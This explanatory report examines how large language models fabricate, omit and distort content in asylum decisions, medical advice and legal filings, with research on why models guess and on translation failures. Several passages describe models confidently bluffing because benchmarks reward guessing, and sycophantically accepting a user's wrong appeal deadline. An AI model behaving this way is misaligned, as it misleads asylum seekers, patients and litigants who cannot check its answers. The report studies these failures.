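# Wrong translations, wrong diagnoses and invented references from large language models in immigration, health and law

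## What goes wrong, and why the person affected often cannot tell

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Asylum caseworkers, doctors, patients, lawyers and people who cannot afford a lawyer now use these programs to translate evidence, summarise interviews, get advice and draft documents. Some of what the programs produce is false or leaves out something important. Because the same process produces true and false sentences, and both read equally smoothly, the wording seldom reveals an error, and the person affected is often the least able to check for one.

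### How a language model produces text

*Introduction to Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, uses the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the" to explain how a model generates text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Here "mat" gets 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remainder. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It generates a refusal letter or a discharge summary in the same way.

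The probabilities come from training. Developers run huge amounts of text through the model, compare its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable. They then train the model for a shorter period to follow instructions.

A language model that predicts words well can answer questions. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a sentence that breaks off just before the name of the actress who played Rose in the film *Titanic*. Her name is the most probable continuation, so the prediction supplies a fact. The model's parameters make some continuations more probable than others, but it has no cast list to consult. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*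 (2025) warns judges that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that the most likely combination of words may not be the most accurate answer. It adds that the law in such answers is often based heavily on American and historic material.

The task is different when the model is given a document. A tool that summarises an asylum interview gives the model the transcript and an instruction, and the model predicts a summary from both. Anyone who has the transcript can compare the summary with it. But the model's parameters still affect the output, so the summary can contain details that are typical of asylum interviews but absent from this one.

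In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval, the system first searches for documents that seem relevant, such as clinical guidelines or court judgments, and adds them to the question before the model answers. Jiang explains that this changes the model's input but not its parameters. The answer can be more current and can name its sources, but the search may fetch the wrong document, or the model may misreport the right one.

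### Four kinds of error

Researchers usually classify errors by what the text conflicts with. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, separates output that contradicts knowledge about the world from output that departs from the material in the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the second kind, in which a news article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 but the summary says the regulator rejected it. The same review finds that researchers use several overlapping schemes and have not agreed on one. Missing information does not fit neatly into these schemes. *HAD* (2025), which describes a detector for such errors, classifies the omission of key details as faulty inference, along with confused dates and reversed causes.

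Sorting errors by what it would take to notice them is more useful to someone who has to rely on the output. A fabrication is content that the model presents as fact but that has no basis in its source or in the world; many writers call this a hallucination. An omission is a fact in the source that matters to the decision but is missing from the output. A distortion is something from the source that the output includes but changes. A wrong judgement is a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts. The examples in the table are invented.

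| Kind of error | Immigration | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | An interview summary mentions a brother in Leeds. The applicant never spoke of a brother. | A clinical note records a lung examination that nobody carried out. | A court filing cites a judgment that does not exist. |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a threat from the police. | A summary of a patient's records leaves out a penicillin allergy. | A summary of a tribunal's letter leaves out the deadline for appeal. |
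| Distortion | "They beat my cousin" becomes "my cousin beat them" in translation. | "One tablet a week" becomes "one tablet a day". | A real judgment appears as authority for the opposite of what the court held. |
| Wrong judgement | Every date is right, and the text treats a two-day discrepancy as proof of lying. | The symptoms are right and suggest a heart attack, and the advice is to see a doctor next week. | The statute is quoted correctly and applied to a type of tenancy it does not cover. |

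In law, fabrication can produce a fabricated citation, which refers to a case, paper or statute that does not exist. Distortion can produce an unsupported citation, which refers to a real source that does not say what the writer cites it for. A checker can find a fabricated citation within a minute by searching a case database, but has to read the court's decision to find an unsupported one. To find an omission, the checker must go through the whole source or already know what the answer should contain. Finding a wrong judgement requires knowledge of the subject.

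Omissions are hard to notice because a reader can check every sentence of an answer and find each one true without learning what is missing. In medical advice, they appear to be a larger problem than wrong statements. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 recent language models and four medical retrieval tools on cases from 100 consultations in which family doctors and other generalists had put written questions to specialists. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. That share may be somewhat too high, because the automatic grader was strict and often scored an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models, which all scored above zero for harm from omissions and generally lower for harm from wrong statements. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for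 wrong statements. Those scores came from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

### From output to harm

An error in a text harms people only when someone acts on it, and that person may mistake it for a different problem. In a hypothetical case, a woman tells an asylum interviewer, through an interpreter, that two militiamen came to her father's house before she fled. The transcript records the visit, but a language model leaves it out of its summary. The caseworker reads the summary, then a later statement in which the woman's lawyer describes the visit, and concludes that she has added it to strengthen her claim. The caseworker writes in the refusal letter that her account is inconsistent. If her appeal fails, the state may return her to the country she fled.

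Nothing in the letter shows that a model was used. The summary left out a sentence, and that omission led to a finding about her honesty. She may spend the appeal defending her memory without learning that the summary was at fault. A mistranslation can have the same effect. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions an Afghan woman whose claim failed after an automated system changed "I" to "we".

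At each step somebody could in principle catch the error. The developer tests the model on samples and never sees this interview. The caseworker has the transcript but little reason to read it in full, since the summary is meant to save that time. The lawyer can compare the transcript with the letter, but needs to know that the letter was based on a summary. The applicant knows best what happened to her, but she has the least access to the documents.

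### Who is in a position to notice

When an asylum seeker who speaks Pashto and reads no English has her statement machine-translated for an official who knows no Pashto, neither of them can tell whether the translation is accurate. Pashto is a low-resource language, which means little text is available to train models on. The Lowy Institute notes that in such languages, even a fluent translation can contain errors that a non-speaker cannot detect.

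The design of a system can make this worse. For *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) visited an emergency call centre in Ohio whose software automatically translates text messages to 911. The dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation, but typically cannot read the original. The person texting sees neither the translation nor the name of the language the software detected, and nobody tells them that a machine is translating. Court and colleagues argue that the sender is more likely than the dispatcher to catch a mistake, since many people with limited English can still recognise a bad English translation of their own words. Their account is based on one centre, and they had no log of real emergencies to analyse.

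In British asylum cases, even claimants with perfect English cannot object to errors in an AI summary of their interview, because they never receive it. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses one AI tool to summarise interviews and another to answer questions about country policy. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that officials do not tell claimants when AI has summarised their case, and that the ministry's experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. According to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, claimants can correct the record of the interview but are not allowed to see the summary that the decision-maker reads.

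Patients can read every word of a chatbot's answer but lack the training to judge it. Someone who asks about chest pain and gets a sensible answer cannot tell that a doctor would have asked one more question. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, says that some users turn to chatbots to diagnose themselves and that nearly all who use them for health find the information helpful. This measures satisfaction, and people who received a wrong answer but have not yet come to harm will probably also say it was helpful. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the US health policy organisation KFF, found that difficulty paying for or reaching care is part of the reason people use chatbots, especially younger adults. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from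 NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, who also have the most difficulty getting a second opinion.

Judges are much better equipped to notice errors because they know the law, they have the case database, and in most disputes an opposing party gains by exposing a false reference. The UK Judiciary's guidance lists signs that a submission may have come from a chatbot: unfamiliar cases, American spelling, the two sides citing different bodies of case law on the same issue, and persuasive prose that contains obvious errors of substance. A submission that uses British spelling and cites real English cases for the wrong point will show few of these signs. People who represent themselves do not have the database and are not used to searching one. According to the guidance, a chatbot may be the only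 source of advice for some of them, and they rarely have the skills to check its answers.

Even people who can check may not do so. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports a Canadian case in which the adjudicator relied on a nonexistent citation against a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. A Federal Court judge said the error undermined the decision.

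### Error rate and severity

Users need to know how serious a system's errors are as well as how often it makes them. Suppose one summarising tool makes a mistake in 100 of every 1,000 interviews, always a misspelt place name, while a second makes a mistake in 10, each time omitting the applicant's account of torture. If omitting that account does a hundred times as much damage as a misspelling, the second tool causes ten times as much harm (10 × 100 against 100 × 1). A buyer who compares only accuracy will still choose the second tool, because it is 99% accurate and the first is 90% accurate.

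European law builds on the same idea. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists migration, asylum and the administration of justice among the Act's high-risk areas. When the European Commission considers adding to the high-risk list, *Article 7* directs it to weigh how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed, and outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. The Commission must also weigh imbalances of power and the vulnerability of the people affected.

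Similar errors can differ in how easily they can be undone. If a clerk finds a fabricated citation before the hearing, fixing it takes an afternoon and causes some embarrassment. If the citation ends up in a final decision, undoing it takes an appeal, which comes too late for someone the state has already deported to a place where others want to kill them. A critical error here means one that could change a legal outcome, a treatment or a person's safety, however rarely it occurs.

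To measure how severe errors could be, Wu and colleagues had panels of three physicians rate 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counted as a severe error, but only if all three physicians agreed. In tests run mostly in May and June 2026, following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. No patients were treated on the advice, so these figures reflect judgements about what could happen if a doctor treated the answer as complete.

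Wu and colleagues note that the same models have reached the ceiling of the standard medical knowledge benchmarks and have outscored doctors in studies of diagnostic reasoning. But an examination score is an average over many questions, so it can stay near the top even if a few answers in a hundred would injure someone. High accuracy may even make those few answers more dangerous, because a doctor who has seen two hundred good answers checks the next one less carefully, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

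OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item of December 2026 that relays a Bloomberg report. At that scale, an error that affects one user in a million each week affects 1,200 people a week. In the KFF poll, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and Wu and colleagues put the share of American physicians who use language models at 66%. The models in use are not always the most capable ones. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office tools run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

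Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what would happen without the model. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing for their patients had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any model they tested. For a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, a flawed answer may well be better than none. In translation, promoters often compare the machine with having no language help at all, and Court and colleagues object to that comparison. For emergency services, the fair comparison is with a qualified interpreter, because American law requires them to provide language access and the Ohio city already supplied human interpreters for voice calls.

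## Why language models state false things fluently

Fabrications start in training, which teaches a model the patterns of language much more reliably than individual facts. They persist partly because most tests give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, combines these two explanations. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

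### Sorting true statements from false ones

The argument starts with labelling statements as valid or invalid, a task that seems easier than writing. A tester mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of false but plausible ones, and a program has to label each one. Any language model can do this because it gives every possible text a probability. The tester counts a statement as valid if its probability is above a cut-off, which Kalai and colleagues set at 1 divided by the number of possible false statements.

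A model that sorts badly will also write badly. If a false statement lands above the cut-off, the model gives it a high probability and will produce it fairly often. If a true statement lands below, the model gives it too little probability, and most of the missing share has gone to false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of false ones. The last term, δ (delta), is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does. Both subtracted terms are usually small. The first is small because most questions have far more wrong answers than right ones. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling one group of probabilities up or down.

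If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing favours one date over another, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. The sorter then labels every date invalid, including the right one. True statements make up half the test, so the sorter's error rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a date picked at random would be wrong.

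Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn them almost perfectly. It can also learn how a hospital letter or a court judgment usually sounds, but the details of one patient or case may appear nowhere in its training text. When the model invents those details, it writes them in the same correct, professional prose as real ones.

### Facts that appear only once

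Many facts appear in training data more often than a birthday that is never mentioned but less often than the capital of France. For these, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. A naturalist who has caught many species exactly once can assume that many more remain uncaught. Similarly, if a large share of the birthdays in a training set appear only once, many other birthdays are probably missing from it. This gives a second lower bound on the error rate, roughly equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

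The full formula subtracts corrections that depend on the amount of training data. With 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the corrections total about 2 percentage points, which leaves a minimum of 18%. With one million examples, the minimum is about 8%. Both figures assume that δ is zero. A revised version of the argument, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that later experiments by other researchers largely confirm the relationship.

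Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. The facts that decide an asylum claim are often very rare in that text: the name of a village, the commander of a local militia, the date of a raid that one newspaper reported. By the same reasoning, a model should be less accurate on a rare drug interaction or an obscure tribunal decision than on the standard treatment for asthma.

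Invented references do not fit this explanation well. Authors publicise their work, so a real paper usually appears in several places, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They put letter-counting errors in the same category. Models read text in tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. Searching a case database may therefore prevent more invented case names than adding training text would.

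### Assumptions and objections

The proofs simplify by assuming that all the training text is true, that the set of plausible texts is finite, and that users ask the same sorts of questions that appear in training. The bound on one-off facts also assumes that each question has a single right answer, chosen at random, and only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues argue that real conditions are mostly worse, since training text contains errors that models repeat. That seems right about the quality of the text but is less convincing about randomness, because many facts come with clues. The ending of a drug's name often indicates its class, so a model that has seen the drug once, or never, can do better than chance at guessing the class.

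*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, calls two of that work's assumptions "significant simplifications": that the model answers no particular question, and that every statement in its training data is true. The paper does not reject the results, and the 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues already covers questions. Under the older framework's odd definition of hallucination, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues avoid this in 2025 by counting only plausible falsehoods as errors, but they give them all the same weight, so a wrong date for a dissertation counts as much as a fatal dose.

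Kalai and colleagues reject other researchers' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never state a falsehood. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer them. The theorem's lower bounds apply to models that have only learned to imitate text. Developers then train these models further, partly to reduce false answers, so the theorem alone cannot explain why finished products still give them.

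### What the tests reward

To explain why language models state false things, Kalai and colleagues look at how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer or saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may earn 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with factual errors may earn 5 or 6.

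Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. O4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer added a point and a wrong answer subtracted one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 and o4-mini about −56 per hundred questions.

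The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) With a confidence of 0.6, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better. With a confidence of 0.9, answering scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, so it is better than abstaining.

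| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at confidence 0.6 | Expected score at confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

The right penalty for a mistake depends on how much harm it could do. Kalai and colleagues compare an invented expansion of an acronym with a wrong weight limit for a lift, which could do far more harm. A wrong appeal deadline could also do serious harm, so it should carry a heavy penalty.

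In February 2026 they tested how such scoring would change the ranking of a simple safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. A developer seeking a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

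The experiment shows that the usual scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but not that developers would build more cautious products if the leaderboards changed. Users also hardly ever state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask about a rash or a visa. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, a guess can still earn points under ordinary grading.

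### How a model settles whether to answer

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside the model, which the statistical argument leaves out. Some look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that go with something recognisable, such as a name or a polite tone. Ferrando and colleagues, and Anthropic in its 2025 circuit-tracing work, linked false answers to misfires in the parts of a model that recognise people, places and other entities. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) summarises the 2025 account as saying that a model abstains by default, and that features that respond to a recognised entity suppress this default.

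This would explain why a partly familiar name is risky. Suppose a judge's name appears in hundreds of articles, and someone asks how she ruled in a minor housing case. The name is familiar enough to suppress the model's default answer, "I don't know", but the model has no information about that case, so it invents a plausible ruling. If the name had been completely unfamiliar, the model would have been more likely to say it didn't know.

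Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, followed this up in September by testing ten small open models from five families. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that did not contain the answer, and questions that needed several documents, one of which they had removed. Just before a model produced its first word, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to do whichever scored higher.

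The gap between the two scores also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the scores favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores therefore reflected that something was missing from the unanswerable questions, but they still favoured answering 27% of them, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

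Nguyen and colleagues traced the lean towards answering to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components in the earlier layers push the model towards answering, and those in later layers push the other way, often too weakly to reverse the effect. Strengthening the later components even a thousandfold barely changed the number of unsupported answers. Using a small separate program that read the activity of all these components gave 12.2 percentage points more correct decisions about whether to answer than following the models' own lean. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That description fits questions a model could have recognised as unanswerable better than cases where the model has learned something false. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters. The program also worked on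 some with 27 to 35 billion, but the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

It is less clear whether models have internal features that specifically mark invention. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* found features for the language of refusal, including hedges, apologies and official-sounding politeness, but none that marked a made-up answer. *HalluSAE* (2026), which describes a detector, did find features associated with particular mistakes, such as replacing one number or name with another. Some distortions may therefore be detectable inside a model even if there is no general signal for fabrication. Uncertainty checks at the time of use are designed to pick up signals of this kind, but a person reading a chatbot's reply sees only the text.

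### Why the tone is a poor guide

A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers a probability of 70% each, about 70 of them are correct. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, based on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, the model's probabilities closely matched its results. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the responses they want. This is because the first stage rewards accurate probabilities, while later stages reward whatever the graders prefer. That is still true, though GPT-4 is long out of date.

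Most users never see a model's internal probabilities, so even good ones would not help them. They see only the wording, and a model can write "certainly" or "the applicant has 14 days" whether the probability behind it is high or low. Asking the model how sure it is has not been reliable. Kalai and colleagues report that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. They also point out that good calibration is not enough, because a model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. A patient who ignored the percentage would still act on the wrong answer.

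Precise details can also mislead, because people tend to assume that somebody who gives an exact date has looked it up. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be honest, because a season earns no marks when a test requires a date. An exact dose or paragraph number in a chatbot's answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has a source for it.

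*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, explains that later training on human feedback makes models more helpful but also produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. Suppose a man writes, "I have 28 days to appeal, so what should I do first?" when the limit is 14. A good adviser would correct the number first. A model may instead accept it and produce an otherwise sensible four-week plan that misses the deadline.

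Ordinary prediction probably also leads models to accept false premises, since most written answers accept the premises of the question. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably decline to answer when a question contained a false premise or lacked necessary context. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the problem. Researchers test for the same weakness by planting a false detail in a patient's case. People who know least about a subject are the most likely to include a false premise in their questions.

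### How often current models abstain or answer wrongly

AA-Omniscience, a test from the AI measurement company Artificial Analysis, contains difficult factual questions in six fields, including health and law, and separates wrong answers from abstentions. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule above with a penalty of 1. When the test appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

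Scores have risen quickly since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, leads at its highest effort setting with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. The table compares it with the most accurate models on two earlier 2026 versions of the ranking, as recorded on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction, so they may be off by a point.

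| Ranking | Most accurate model | Correct | Net score | Wrong | Partial answer or abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% |
| Late 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

Between the two Claude models, wrong answers fell by half, while partial answers and abstentions stayed at about 9%. The newer model seems to have improved mainly by getting more questions right, although the questions changed, so the comparison is inexact. When Claude Fable 5.2 did not get a question right, it still gave a wrong answer more than half the time, rather than a partial answer or an abstention.

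Artificial Analysis calls that last proportion the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%. A model that got 10 questions right, got 4 wrong and declined 86 would also have a rate of about 4%, even though 4 of its 14 answers were wrong. Very small models can do well on this measure. LFM3-1.7B scores 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B came first in an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking with 1%. A buyer who looks only at the hallucination rate may choose a system that seldom answers, while looking only at accuracy may lead to one that guesses.

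The test measures what models can recall, so it is little help in judging whether a summary leaves out a threat or a translation reverses who attacked whom. Good results for the newest models also don't apply to older ones still in use, such as the one behind the Home Office's asylum tools.

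## Mistranslated testimony, evidence and medical instructions

A model can translate a witness statement wrongly but fluently when the original leaves out a word that English requires, uses an expression in a local sense, or is in a dialect or spelling that was rare in the model's training data. These errors are not failures to recall facts about the witness, because the statement contains those facts.

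### Common translation errors

Spanish speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so "llegó" can mean that he, she or it arrived. Dari, one of Afghanistan's main languages, has a single word for "he" and "she". A translator working into English has to choose a pronoun. A human translator can check the rest of the statement or ask the person who wrote it, but a tool that works one sentence at a time has to guess. Language models can read the whole statement, which should help if it shows elsewhere who or what is meant.

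Translation tools can mistranslate names because many are also ordinary words. Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported in 2023 that translation apps had turned names in asylum papers into months and mixed up pronouns. If a month replaces a brother's name, the account loses its mention of him and gains a false date, which an official may later compare with other dates in the file.

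Tools also take colloquial words literally. *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, a web page from the translator network Respond Crisis Translation, describes an asylum seeker who said that "mi jefe" had abused her. She was using a common expression for her father, but the tool translated it literally as "my boss". This made the domestic violence she described look like workplace violence, and the authorities at first refused her asylum. A translator interviewed for Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) had tested tools that could not translate some Dari dialect words for relatives, or some military ranks. A former soldier who fought alongside American forces may need to give his rank to explain why he is in danger.

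A nearly correct translation can still fail at its purpose. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, retells a 2017 traffic stop in Kansas. A trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. It produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The driver said yes, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court excluded the evidence because the driver had not clearly consented to a search.

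The same post describes another error from 2017, in which the translation had no basis in the original. A Palestinian builder posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning", and Facebook's software translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. According to reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest.

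Patients and parents can notice some errors in translated medical instructions but not others. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a children's hospital in Seattle. "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", which a parent would recognise as a mistake. A warning to check the position of a feeding tube became a warning about a "test tube". In a plan for days when a child feels unwell, the tool kept "I do not feel good" but dropped the next sentence, which said to take rescue medicines. Someone who reads only the translation cannot tell that a sentence is missing, and a lost "not" or a changed dose is just as hard to spot.

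### How "I" became "we"

In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, worked with a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. According to Rest of World, a US judge had already rejected the woman's asylum claim because her written statement didn't match her interviews. She had said in the interviews that she went through one particular event alone, but the English version of the statement seemed to place other people there with her. Mirkhail reviewed the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

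A single mistranslated word can make testimony look false. Suppose the woman wrote, "I hid in the cellar until they left", and the tool produced, "We hid in the cellar until they left." The place, the order of events and the grammar are all correct, but she has already told the official that nobody was with her. The official now has two accounts that both seem to be hers, and they conflict on a point she could hardly have forgotten. If nobody suspects the translation, the most likely explanation is that she made part of it up.

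Respond Crisis Translation describes what appears to be the same case and says that the tool changed every "I" in the statement to "we". The repetition makes the error worse, because a statement with "we" throughout looks like a deliberate account of a group, while a single "we" might look like a slip. Somebody who reads Pashto could have settled the matter in minutes by checking the original. Respond says its translators' intervention eventually won the case.

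The tool in this case was older translation software, and ChatGPT came out two years later. The Facebook and Google Translate cases from 2017 also involved older tools, and so, as far as anyone has established, did the problems journalists reported in 2023. These cases show how a small error can become a finding that someone lied, but not how often a 2026 language model would make the same error. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* says that machine mistranslations still cause refusals and that the organization's staff help to appeal them, but it does not count the cases or name the tools involved.

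### Why some languages fare worse

Models translate Pashto less well than Spanish mainly because they were trained on less Pashto. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for signs of this in the tokens that models use. They tested 15 models and translation systems on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 examples per pair.

Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Qian and Scherrer took a sample of text in one language, split it into tokens and counted how many different ones appeared. They call the result the token activation rate:

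token activation rate = different tokens used in the sample ÷ all tokens in the vocabulary

For the Arabic sample, the small Chinese model Qwen3-4B used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in its vocabulary, or 1.63%. A low rate usually means that the vocabulary has few whole words from that language, so the model has to build words from short fragments. As a rough illustration, a model that picks each token correctly 99% of the time will get a one-token word right 99% of the time, but a six-token word only about 94% of the time (0.99⁶).

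Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low rates in nearly all the models, and translations were worse in pairs that included them. For most models, the correlation between the rate and an automatic quality score was between 0.47 and 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2 in chat mode, at 0.32. Differences between the two languages in a pair also affected quality. The models translated less well from Chinese to French than from French to Italian, although they had good coverage of all three.

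The rate stands in for how much of a language a model saw in training, which most developers do not disclose. Qian and Scherrer checked it against two models whose developers do disclose this, and the rankings agreed fairly well. They did not test Pashto, Dari or Kurdish, and they note that a correlation does not establish a cause. A poor vocabulary may be another result of having little training text. Letting a model reason at length before it translates does not reliably help. The reasoning models wrote more when the target language had a low rate, but the extra text was associated with better translations in the Qwen models and worse ones in DeepSeek's.

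Language pairs that do not include English also scored lower on average, which matters when a Pashto speaker claims asylum in Greece. Context reports that many systems translate through English. An error in the translation into English can therefore carry over into the final language.

Translation quality also depends on which language is being translated into which. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested four freely downloadable systems on Covid-19 texts in 30 languages. The table gives results for Aya-101, which was designed for 101 languages. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a human translation. By the paper's rule of thumb, a score below 20 means that much of the information is lost, and a score above 35 generally means a reader can understand the text.

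| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 24.9 | 36.0 |
| Southern Pashto | 19.0 | 33.7 |
| Dari | 17.4 | 34.4 |
| Tigrinya | 4.7 | 26.7 |
| Kurdish Sorani | 2.0 | 27.9 |

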